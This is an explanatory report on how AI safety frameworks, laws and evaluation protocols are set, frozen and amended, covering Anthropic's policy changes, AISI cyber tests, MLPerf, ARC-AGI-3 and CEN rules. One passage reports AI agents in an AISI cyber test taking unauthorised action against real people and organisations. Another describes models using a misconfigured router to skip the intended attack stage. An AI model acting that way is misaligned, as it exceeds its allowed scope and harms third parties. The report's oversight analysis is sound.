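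The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people want the old rule back, since the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who favour faster AI development. The criticism of the February decision itself is harder to dismiss. A promise to stop is useful to outsiders mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that stopping would do so. If it had made a conditional promise in 2023, employees, customers and lawmakers would have known what they were relying on. In Anthropic's defence, it would be hard to admire a company for keeping a promise when it believed that doing so would make the world less safe, and Anthropic announced the change openly instead of quietly reinterpreting the old text.

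*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company can therefore still pause without a binding rule, and it can also choose when to end the pause. In an essay that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The February revision moved Anthropic away from being required to hold models back and towards relying on its own willingness to do so.

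### What the laws require when a framework changes

None of the three main sets of rules gives an outsider a vote on a framework.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duty when a framework changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's |
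| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Record the version, date, changes and reasons; send the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of very large models with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, review it at least once a year, and explain how they revise it. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only California's attorney general can sue. The commitments in a company's framework are enforceable only until the company changes them.

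The 30 days start when the developer modifies its framework. Suppose the invented limit on unsafe answers were part of such a framework. On 1 March the developer raises the limit from 10% to 25%, and on 2 March it releases the system that scored 20%. It has until 31 March to publish the new limit and its reasons. The developer must include a summary of its risk assessment with the release, and that summary might reveal the change sooner, but the law doesn't require notice before the new limit takes effect. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a change by the date the change takes effect.

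The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, would have gone further by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have escaped that ban by amending its own policy. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act's text close to that of California's law. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

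The EU Code places more limits on a framework's content. A developer that signs it agrees to keep its framework at least in line with the state of the art and to reassess it every year, or sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate. A signatory that weakened a threshold would therefore have to explain the change and argue that the new threshold is adequate. The AI Office can't veto an amendment in advance, but from August 2026 the Commission can fine general-purpose model developers that break the AI Act, the law underlying the Code.

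Under the Code, companies must also divide responsibility for severe risks between four functions: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, has a checklist for doing this. Such a division could prevent one executive from setting a threshold, missing it and then rewriting it. At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes policy changes, approves deployments and interprets unclear clauses. The board and an annual outside review of procedure provide some separation, but the review does not assess whether the decisions were sound.

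The laws may also apply to a different document from the one people argue about. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address California's law and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practices, some of which go beyond the law. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company could weaken its voluntary policy without being legally required to justify the change.

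#### Whether disclosure restrains a change

Publication has led to at least some corrections. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appeared, readers pointed out that its research threshold could refer to either the speed of AI progress or researchers' productivity. They also thought it was unclear whether Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. Version 3.1 addressed both points within six weeks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy, including the two revised thresholds, so a reader who missed the change log could still find them.

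The objections to the February revision had no comparable effect. Nine months later, Anthropic's promises to delay still depended on competitors, even though people it presumably wants to persuade had criticized the revision. A company that believes in its reasons for a change can publish them and keep the change. Disclosure probably does more to deter changes that a company would be embarrassed to explain, such as raising a limit the night before a launch because the model had failed. But deterred changes leave no record, so there is no good way to count them.

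Companies can reduce disclosure through the same amendment procedure. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. Fewer people can now compare the full evidence with the published conclusion.

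### Government institutes that choose their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation founded in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of risks from advanced AI. It tests models from several companies, usually under voluntary agreements. No outside committee votes on its tasks, scoring or computing budgets.

These choices affect the results. For an attack simulation with 32 steps, AISI gave the leading models it tested ten attempts each and up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. In research listed in its catalogue, AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The same models could look safer if an institute set the limit at 10 million tokens.

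Speed is the best argument for leaving such choices to the institute. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that simulation, in April 2026, and by December AISI needed a much harder one. The enquiry and formal vote for a European standard alone take 20 weeks. AISI also had to act quickly after it discovered that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an account of the incident and tightened the security of its test systems, a step few people would want delayed until a committee could meet.

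The other argument for letting a company or institute change its tests alone is secrecy. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and the details of a test for weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous. Companies are also less likely to give access to unreleased models if a large committee of competitors will see the results. These are reasons to hide the tasks and some findings, but not the scoring rule, the number of attempts or mistakes in the setup.

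### When the test does not go to plan

AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It is meant to test whether a model can find its own way into a well-defended network where nobody has deliberately planted a weakness, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the test, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

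On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much shorter time than the median in its headline, presumably because it refers to the fastest run.

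The models also had an advantage that AISI had not intended. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services and the servers that control logins without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. AISI disclosed this along with a long list of other limitations of different kinds.

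| Condition | Origin | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Design choice | More success than with the public product |
| Automated protection but no active defenders | Design choice | Easier than a network with a security team |
| Some Windows security features off | Technical compromise | Easier |
| No human help, limited budget | Design choice | Harder than for a skilled attacker using the model |
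| Router let models pose as insiders | Setup error | Easier; models could skip the first stage |
| One GPT-6 Astra run stopped early | Infrastructure fault | One result missing |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault halted its twelfth. Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 74% to 100%. Counting the halted run as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra an interval of about 62% to nearly 100%. The missing run matters little because GPT-6 Astra usually succeeds whether or not that run counts as a failure.

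The router is a more serious problem because every run on the same network has the same easy way in, so repeating the test doesn't average out its effect. If all three models had this advantage, comparing them is still informative, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite it. But the result is weaker evidence that the newer models could have broken in from outside.

That distinction matters for OpenAI's own threshold. A model can reach the Critical level by carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both models, and the models' original security research is good evidence of novelty. The router error casts some doubt on "end-to-end", because the models could bypass the opening stage of the attack. A model can also meet the threshold by finding serious unknown flaws in many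 well-defended real systems, so the rating doesn't depend entirely on this test.

When test conditions depart from the plan, a tester should report what it intended, what happened instead, when it noticed, and which runs were affected. It should also report how many successful runs used the unintended route and whether the model still succeeds once the fault is fixed. If it can't repeat the test, it should state which conclusions still hold. If it does, it should keep the original result public, because otherwise it could fix only the faults that produced unwelcome results. AISI's disclosure lets readers identify the weak point, which is much better than giving them only a success rate.

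AISI nevertheless decided on its own that the error didn't invalidate the test. In MLPerf, a competing company could have objected, and a committee would have ruled on the objection. A small outside panel with access to the logs could rule on such errors for AISI without seeing the test in advance or delaying it.

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has similar discretion. It is part of NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, as well as openly available models, which need no agreement. In its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it measured models' performance, cost and security, and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The White House had called for this last kind of test in its AI Action Plan that July, so a political decision helped determine what CAISI measured.

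Governments can also change an institute's overall priorities. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. Neither government needed the consent of the companies, researchers or foreign governments that used the institutes' results.

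Joint tests reduce this dependence on one government's choices. AISI and CAISI together evaluated the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. Two institutes can catch each other's technical errors, and neither can quietly change a shared test. But they are less likely to challenge a choice that suits both governments.

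## How a protocol is frozen, and what still moves

Companies and institutes that can rewrite their own tests can also commit to freezing them for a while. A freeze stops people from changing the test once they have seen the scores. It also keeps results comparable, because a system tested in June faces the same requests and the same scorer as one tested in January.

The freeze has to start before anyone sees a result, so that no one can change the criteria to fit it. It can end soon afterwards if that is its only purpose, but keeping results comparable requires a freeze that lasts until the last system in the comparison has been tested, which may take years.

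### Ways to fix a test in advance

Testers can combine several methods of freezing.

| Method | What it fixes | How an outsider can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version | The published text | Compare copies | Anything the text doesn't specify |
| Code freeze | The software that runs and scores the test | Compare the code's identifier | Outside services that the code calls |
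| Published hash | Hidden prompts or answers | Recompute the hash from the file | Whether the prompts are any good |
| Advance registration | The analysis and the rule for passing | Compare the report with the plan | Choices the plan doesn't mention |
| Citation of a dated edition | The edition a law or contract relies on | Read the citation | Whatever that edition leaves to its users |

Freezing code requires an exact way to identify it. Programmers use a commit hash, a string that identifies one saved state of the code. An example entry in MLPerf's rules identifies a piece of software by both version number and commit hash, which is safer than using the version number alone because two copies with the same version number can differ.

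Hashes can also freeze material that has to stay secret. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A tester with 12,000 hidden prompts can publish the hash of the prompt file before the test and keep the prompts private. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the prompts haven't changed.

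Publishing a hash doesn't hide a short secret well. If the tester hashes only a pass mark, anyone can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until revealing the pass mark. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of three pass marks and later reveal whichever one suits it, so the tester has to declare in advance which hash counts. A matching hash still doesn't prove that the tester used the file. To check that, an auditor needs the logs of the run.

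Advance registration matters most when a tester has many settings to choose from. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing on any one run, and its developer tries six settings and reports the best result. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Registering a single setting in advance would keep it at 20%. MLPerf requires a limited form of advance registration. Companies entering an inference round must describe some of their methods, such as how they transformed the model's weights, a week before they submit results.

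Standards bodies usually freeze a reference by adding a year. The 2026 CEN-CENELEC rules cite a vocabulary standard as EN 45020:2006 and another part of the same rules without a date. Only the dated reference stays fixed. A standard that names a version of AILuminate fixes its reference in the same way. CEN and CENELEC publish amendments as separate documents that change a standard's technical provisions, so a contract that cites EN 18286:2026 should specify whether later amendments apply.

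### MLPerf's calendar

MLPerf freezes a benchmark in stages. The table shows the calendar in its 2024 rules, with the shorter times for the inference suite alongside.

| Weeks before submission | General calendar | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Model frozen | |
| 16 | Code complete; only bug fixes from now on | |
| 14 | | Model frozen |
| 12 | Reference training results due (training and high-performance computing only) | |
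| 9 | | Code frozen |
| 4 | Code final; no more bug fixes | |
| 0 | Companies submit results | Companies submit results |

The model is frozen first because companies spend months tuning their chips and software to it. Changing the model at week 6 would waste much of that work and favour whichever company happened to be ready for the new one. The code can stay open to corrections for longer, since many faults appear only when several companies try to run it.

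Much then depends on what the working group accepts as a bug. A fault in the timing code that makes every system look slower is clearly a bug. Lowering the accuracy a model must reach changes the test, but a company that can't reach the target has a reason to call it a correction. Submitters can also amend an unworkable schedule by a two-thirds vote.

Inference companies get six fewer weeks with a fixed model, but the group can choose a newer one. The shorter schedule probably suits inference because running a trained model takes far less time than training one. The rules are not entirely clear on whether bug fixes may continue after the inference code freeze at week 9.

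MLPerf withholds a few details until close to the deadline. The chair of an inference round releases the random seeds, which determine the pattern of requests sent to each system, only a week before the deadline, so companies have little time to tune a system to that pattern. Companies can upload encrypted results up to two weeks early and fix problems before the deadline without revealing anything to rivals.

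Companies can still change their entries after the submission deadline. Half an hour after the deadline, the chair sends all submitters a summary of the results. They then have 19 days to file objections, correct their code and, in training rounds, declare which tuning settings they intend to borrow. Until that period ends, a company can also withdraw some or all of its results. It can't change the target after seeing the scores, but it can remove an embarrassing score, and readers of the published table may never know it existed.

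### What CEN's standstill freezes

European standards bodies have a policy called standstill, which restricts competing national standards rather than freezing the text of a European Standard. While CEN or CENELEC is preparing a European Standard, and after it has approved one, the national members may not publish new or revised standards that conflict with it. When the European Standard is finished, they must also withdraw any existing national standards that conflict with it.

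Standstill would prevent the French standards body from publishing a test for chat systems while JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, was drafting one on the same subject, even if JTC 21 was two years late and had rewritten its pass mark several times. The policy spares companies from having to meet dozens of different national tests. It doesn't protect them from a late change to the European test, and it can leave a country with no standard when the European draft is late. Standstill binds only the standards bodies, so MLCommons or a government institute could still publish a test.

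### What moves behind a frozen text

The same frozen protocol can give different results when run twice, because a test depends on things the document names but doesn't control, such as the judge model. The judge's vendor may update it under the same name or withdraw the old version. A 2026 study by Messing, cited by MLCommons, found that disagreement between judges over individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variation in safety test results, depending on the quality of the judges. Testers can detect a changed judge by keeping a set of old answers and rescoring them periodically. For example, a judge that marked 6 of 100 archived answers as unsafe in January and marks 11 of the same answers as unsafe in June has changed.

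Extra computing power can raise a score just as an easier test would. In December 2024, an OpenAI model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning, with almost no limit on computing. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the score at 53% with a budget comparable to those of earlier competitors. Repeated attempts also make a test less reliable. Competitors had made about 10,000 attempts on ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles over four years, and its creators concluded that systems had become overfitted to them even though they were unpublished.

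The system being tested may also change while its name stays the same. Critics accused Meta in 2025 of reporting results for its Llama 4 model from an internal build instead of the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also describes a smaller case from September 2026, when OpenAI raised its published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. A protocol can guard against this by requiring the system's exact version, date and settings, and a new test when any of them changes.

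### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can matter as much as any of these. It determines what the model remembers between steps, which tools it can use and how it receives its instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the visual puzzles, shows how much a different harness can change a score when the tasks stay the same.

The test consists of small games without instructions. A system must work out each game's rules and goal by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the test and keeps the games it uses for official scores off the public internet.

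When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%. The Decoder reported that the leaderboard at the time gave every model the same instructions and allowed no custom harness, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineers'. The foundation had some evidence for this concern, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game it had been prepared for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

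OpenAI disputed the official setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair.

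By September, ARC Prize had decided to run both setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the memory features built by the model's developer. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter runs were also faster and usually cheaper.

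The gap remained in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using an adapter for OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% on the standard harness. The table adds two competing models. Claude Fable 5.2's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and presumably reflects an adapter too.

| Model | With an adapter | Standard harness |
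|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model scores highest with adapters, and Anthropic's scores highest on the standard harness. If a buyer required a score of 80%, all three models would pass with adapters, but only Claude Fable 5.2 would pass on the standard harness. Whoever chose the harness would therefore decide whether the other two passed, without changing the games, the scoring or the pass mark.

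Both sides have a reasonable case. A common harness isn't neutral if it deletes something that one company's models rely on more than another's, and customers will mostly use models with their memory features on. But with an adapter, the score also reflects the developer's engineering, which makes the models themselves harder to compare. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the stronger setup is usually the better choice. TNW points out that OpenAI's adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so an attacker could use them too.

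ARC Prize handled the change well in that it kept the old setup, added the new one and promised to label both. Even so, many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from switching Astra to the adapter. ARC Prize's main list of results also puts the two scores, 99.95% and 7.78%, in a single column.

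The headline figure also depended on which run OpenAI quoted. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and its adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9%, the score at high effort. OpenAI apparently switched to the better run. The difference between these scores hardly matters, but on the standard harness the six levels gave scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a plan registered in advance would have needed to specify the effort level.

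Evaluators may also exceed a limit they have published. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 for each run on the hidden games, but every Astra run in its September table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Perhaps ARC Prize made an exception for an important model, but the policy doesn't provide for exceptions. If it had enforced the cap, it might have had no complete Astra score to publish. A protocol with a spending limit should specify what happens when a run reaches it, because results can differ greatly depending on whether the evaluator stops the run, scores the unfinished games as failures or pays the extra cost.

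### How long a frozen test stays useful

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a long freeze can make a test less useful. On the standard harness, the best score for an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. With adapters, the three models in the table score within 2.5 points of each other, so the test can hardly distinguish between them. If a regulator had set a warning threshold of 50% in March, expecting it to last for years, GPT-6 Astra would have passed it in less than six months.

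MLPerf's freeze lasts nearly 24 weeks, from fixing the model to publishing the results, which is about as long as scores on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from under 1% to 62.7%. This delay matters less for a speed test than for a capability test, which loses most of its value once several systems score close to 100%. A speed test has no maximum score, and it still shows which computer is faster, even though buyers may no longer want to run the frozen model.

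A safety test can also go out of date without anyone noticing. MLCommons warns that a stale benchmark still produces scores and grades, which gradually stop reflecting real risks. Developers may have trained on the prompts, or the prompts may not cover new ways users have found to get harmful answers. The unsafe rate then falls, and the product looks safer than it is.

ARC Prize deals with ageing by releasing a new version of its test roughly once a year, and Faisal reports that it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Between versions, it bars model providers from keeping its hidden games and watches the gap between scores on public and hidden games. A narrowing gap may mean that the hidden games have leaked. ARC Prize admits that some leakage is possible, because it has to send the games to the providers' servers to test their models. Freezing the games can't prevent this, and each test exposes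 them further.

#### The BenchRisk scores

McGregor and colleagues tried to measure how well benchmarks resist this kind of decay. Their project, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. It scores 26 benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity.

The longevity score is an expert judgement about precautions. Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and each precaution reduces one or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, restricts how often they can run it, and the researchers judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points for all the longevity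 failures and convert the total to a scale on which 100 means that the precautions remove all known risk.

AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, the highest of the 26 benchmarks. MLCommons gives the median as 5, while the rounded scores in the paper give 5.5. Most of the benchmarks come from academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train on it. The private version of the original ARC-AGI scored 52 and the public version 9, and they differ mainly in secrecy.

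These scores don't show how long a test will last. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with actual progress on seven benchmarks. The private ARC-AGI lasted longest, but they consider the sample far too small to draw conclusions. Scorers also disagree. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which the paper calls moderate agreement overall.

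BenchRisk has close ties to MLCommons, which calls it "independent". The researchers developed the method within MLCommons working groups, starting with an early version of the MLCommons safety benchmark and then AILuminate. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, and the paper thanks Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, for significant comments. The paper acknowledges that the method may favour the benchmarks examined first, because they supplied many of the precautions on its list.

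The early version of MLCommons's safety benchmark scored only 21 for longevity, so the method didn't reward everything MLCommons made. AILuminate's hidden prompts and limits on repeated testing are real advantages over a public test. But its score of 75 partly measures how well it follows a list of precautions that its own developers helped write. A team without ties to MLCommons could test the score better by tracking whether AILuminate still separates safer systems from less safe ones after several years of use.

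## How an adopted protocol is amended

A test needs changing when it contains a mistake or no longer separates safer systems from less safe ones. A full amendment procedure consists, in order, of a proposal, an assessment of its effects, a comment period, a decision, a new version and a transition to that version. Most bodies let small changes skip some of these steps.

Suppose a consortium member wants to switch the hypothetical chat test to the narrower scorer, which counts only usable instructions as unsafe. The member should submit the exact wording, explain its reasons, and disclose whether its own system fails the current test. The consortium can then run the new scorer on stored answers from earlier tests. If eight of ten systems fail under the old scorer and only three under the new one, commenters will know the change benefits five developers. After the comment period, the consortium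 replies to the comments and votes. If the proposal passes, the consortium issues version 2.0 with a start date and a rule for handling results from version 1.

Rescoring stored answers takes little effort, but it works only for changes to the scorer or the pass mark. To assess new requests or a different number of attempts, the consortium has to run the systems again, and developers may have withdrawn some of them.

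*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) sets out an open specification for recording how the evidence from a test of an AI agent leads to a decision to pass the agent, review it or block it. A proposal to change the specification's meaning must list the parts it affects and its effect on records. Before the maintainers approve it, someone must rebuild a set of reference records under the new rules to show which outcomes would change. For example, a verdict that rests only on AI judges can currently send an agent to human review but cannot block it. If the maintainers let a unanimous panel of AI judges block a release, some reference records could move from "review" to "block" on the same evidence.

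### Corrections, implementation and meaning

*Evaluation Cards*, the scheme for documenting AI tests, divides changes into three classes. The examples below come from the invented chat test.

| Class | Example | Effect on scores | Procedure in *Evaluation Cards* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix a misprinted request | Only where the misprint mattered | One maintainer approves it |
| Implementation | Run the same scorer on faster software | None intended | 7 days for comment |
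| Meaning | Count only usable instructions as unsafe | Can change who passes | 21 days for comment, then lazy consensus |

Bousetouane requires at least 14 days of public comment on a change of meaning, followed by the maintainers' approval. The comment period is shorter than under lazy consensus, but the maintainers must explicitly approve the change, whereas lazy consensus only requires that no one object.

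Short comment periods favour people who follow a project every day. If a patients' group's committee meets every 30 days, a 14-day comment period has a 53% chance (16/30) of falling entirely between two meetings, and a 21-day period has a 30% chance (9/30). The 12-week enquiry on a European standard would include at least two meetings.

A written procedure may also differ from what people do. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021), a study of volunteer groups that maintain shared software, describes one group that copied its lazy consensus rule word for word from a template. Early observation left it unclear whether members often followed the rule. Another group lets others merge an urgent change if the responsible maintainer hasn't replied within seven days. This prevents an absent maintainer from blocking a repair, but it also means that who approves a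 change can depend on whether the maintainer is away.

### The power to classify a change

Whoever decides that a change is only a correction can exempt it from a comment period and a vote. Suppose the vendor of a judge model withdraws the old version, and the steward of the chat test switches to the new one but keeps the written rubric the same. The steward could reasonably call this an implementation change. But if the switch raises the measured rate from 6% to 11%, a system that passed a 10% limit now fails.

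A similar question could arise in *Evaluation Cards*, whose software warns readers when organisations report scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale. In the project's first published data, 94 of the 181 groups of results from several organisations exceeded that limit. Raising it to 10% would change one number in the code and could remove many of the warnings. The change would need a week for comment if classed as an implementation change, or three weeks if classed as a change of meaning, in which case an objection would prevent it from passing by silence.

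Software projects often draw the line differently, by whether a change stops existing programs from working. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and collection of AI test results, requires a formal proposal for breaking changes and some other substantive ones, and its core maintainers decide contested cases. This rule protects programmers better than readers. It covers renaming a data field, which breaks programs even though the results still mean the same thing. But letting a developer's paid contractor count as a "third-party" tester would break no program, and readers would trust some results more than they should. Evaluation Cards takes its data on test runs from Every Eval Ever, so a change to Every Eval Ever could alter what readers of Evaluation Cards see without going through the 21-day comment period that Evaluation Cards uses for its own changes.

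Two methods leave less to the judgement of whoever classifies a change. Bousetouane lists the kinds of change that always count as changes of meaning, including any new or altered scoring rule, type of evidence or record field. The specification also identifies each of its 41 modules by a cryptographic hash, so nobody can alter one unnoticed. The other method is to measure the change's effect by scoring stored answers under both the old and new rules. A steward could treat the change as one of meaning if any system's verdict flips or if more than, say, 2% of the individual answers get a different label. The labels have to be compared answer by answer, because two judges can each mark six answers as unsafe without agreeing on any of them.

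### Changing a European standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, can change a standard in several ways. The table draws on the joint CEN-CENELEC regulations and on more detailed guidance from CEN, some of which is several years old.

| Route | What it is for | Who approves it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum | An accidental error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use | Officers of the responsible committee, usually without a vote | Up to about 10 weeks before issue |
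| Limited technical change after the vote | A defect found before publication | Technical board, in exceptional cases | Before publication |
| Amendment | Any other change to part of the text | National members, as for a new standard | 12-week enquiry, plus a formal vote where required |
| Urgent safety amendment | A health or safety problem that cannot wait | National members, by formal vote | Up to 4 months in all |
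| New edition | A general revision, often after a review | National members, as for a new standard | Review at least every 5 years |

CEN's *Corrigenda on European Standards, Technical Specifications or Technical Reports* sets a ten-week timetable for issuing a corrigendum. The committee's secretary and chair, the head of the working group and CEN's central office have four weeks to assess the request. Drafting takes another four weeks, and the central office has two more to finish and send out the text. National members must then act on the corrigendum immediately. CEN doesn't issue corrigenda to fix harmless misprints or update outdated information.

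The word "ambiguity" gives the officers some discretion. Suppose a standard for the chat test limited "unsafe answers" to 10% without defining them, and a corrigendum explained that the term meant usable instructions. The invented system's rate would fall from 20% to 6%, and the system would pass without any national member having voted. CEN's procedure partly protects against this by requiring the secretary to consult the full committee in case of doubt. CEN can also circulate the correction to its members for two months if they need to check it. The officers must also carefully consider the impact on harmonised standards, which can give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

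CEN-CENELEC apply a stricter test to last-minute edits. After a formal vote, an editor may correct an editorial error only if both the editor and the committee's secretary recognise it immediately and without doubt. Anything less obvious waits for the next review, unless the technical board approves a limited technical change to prevent the publication of a deficient standard. For ordinary standards, this approval requires the same double majority as approval of the standard. The regulations list the votes for standards requested by the European Commission, which include those for the AI Act, but this decision is not on the list.

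National members, trade bodies, scientific organisations and the Commission can all ask for an amendment. According to CEN's *Amendments/Revisions to European Standards* (2017), the committee responsible for the standard decides whether to amend or revise it. CENELEC's *Amendments to European Standards* (2017) also requires the technical board to approve the project. A standard's age limits how it can be changed. EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI providers, came out in July 2026, so CEN should issue corrigenda to it only until July 2029 and amendments only until July 2030, and must review it by July 2031. The review can confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. If a European standard simply adopts an ISO or IEC text, ISO or IEC carries out the review instead.

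Five years is a long time for a standard that contains an AI test, so amendments will probably matter more than reviews. The reform in CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* will make them quicker. From the last quarter of 2026, the formal vote will last four weeks instead of eight. From early 2027, CEN and CENELEC will normally publish a draft directly after a successful enquiry, and hold a formal vote only if the committee has made technical changes since. Committees could already choose to skip the vote when there were no technical changes, but this wasn't the default. If a committee doesn't respond within six weeks of a successful enquiry, the central office will publish the draft.

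This makes the classification of changes more important. If a committee accepts a technical correction from the enquiry, it has to hold another vote, which it can avoid by saving the correction for a later revision. A committee under pressure to finish therefore has a reason to leave a known flaw in the text or to call the repair editorial.

#### When the standard itself is unsafe

The four-month route begins when a national standards body finds a health or safety problem that needs urgent action. The body must propose an amendment at once. The responsible committee drafts it, and the members vote on it without a public enquiry. If the vote fails, the president or a vice-president decides with the director general what to do.

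CEN's *Claims of defective European Standards* lets anyone with objective evidence claim that a published standard harms health or safety. CEN must say within a week whether it will consider the claim, and give its result within seven weeks. In the meantime, the technical board can consider suspending distribution of the standard. The board can then withdraw the standard, order a modification, bring back an earlier edition or take no action. If it takes no action, it must give a clear justification. A researcher can't lodge a formal objection with the Commission, so this may be the most direct way for one to challenge a flawed AI test. It's unclear whether the procedure would cover a test whose only flaw is unfairness to small companies.

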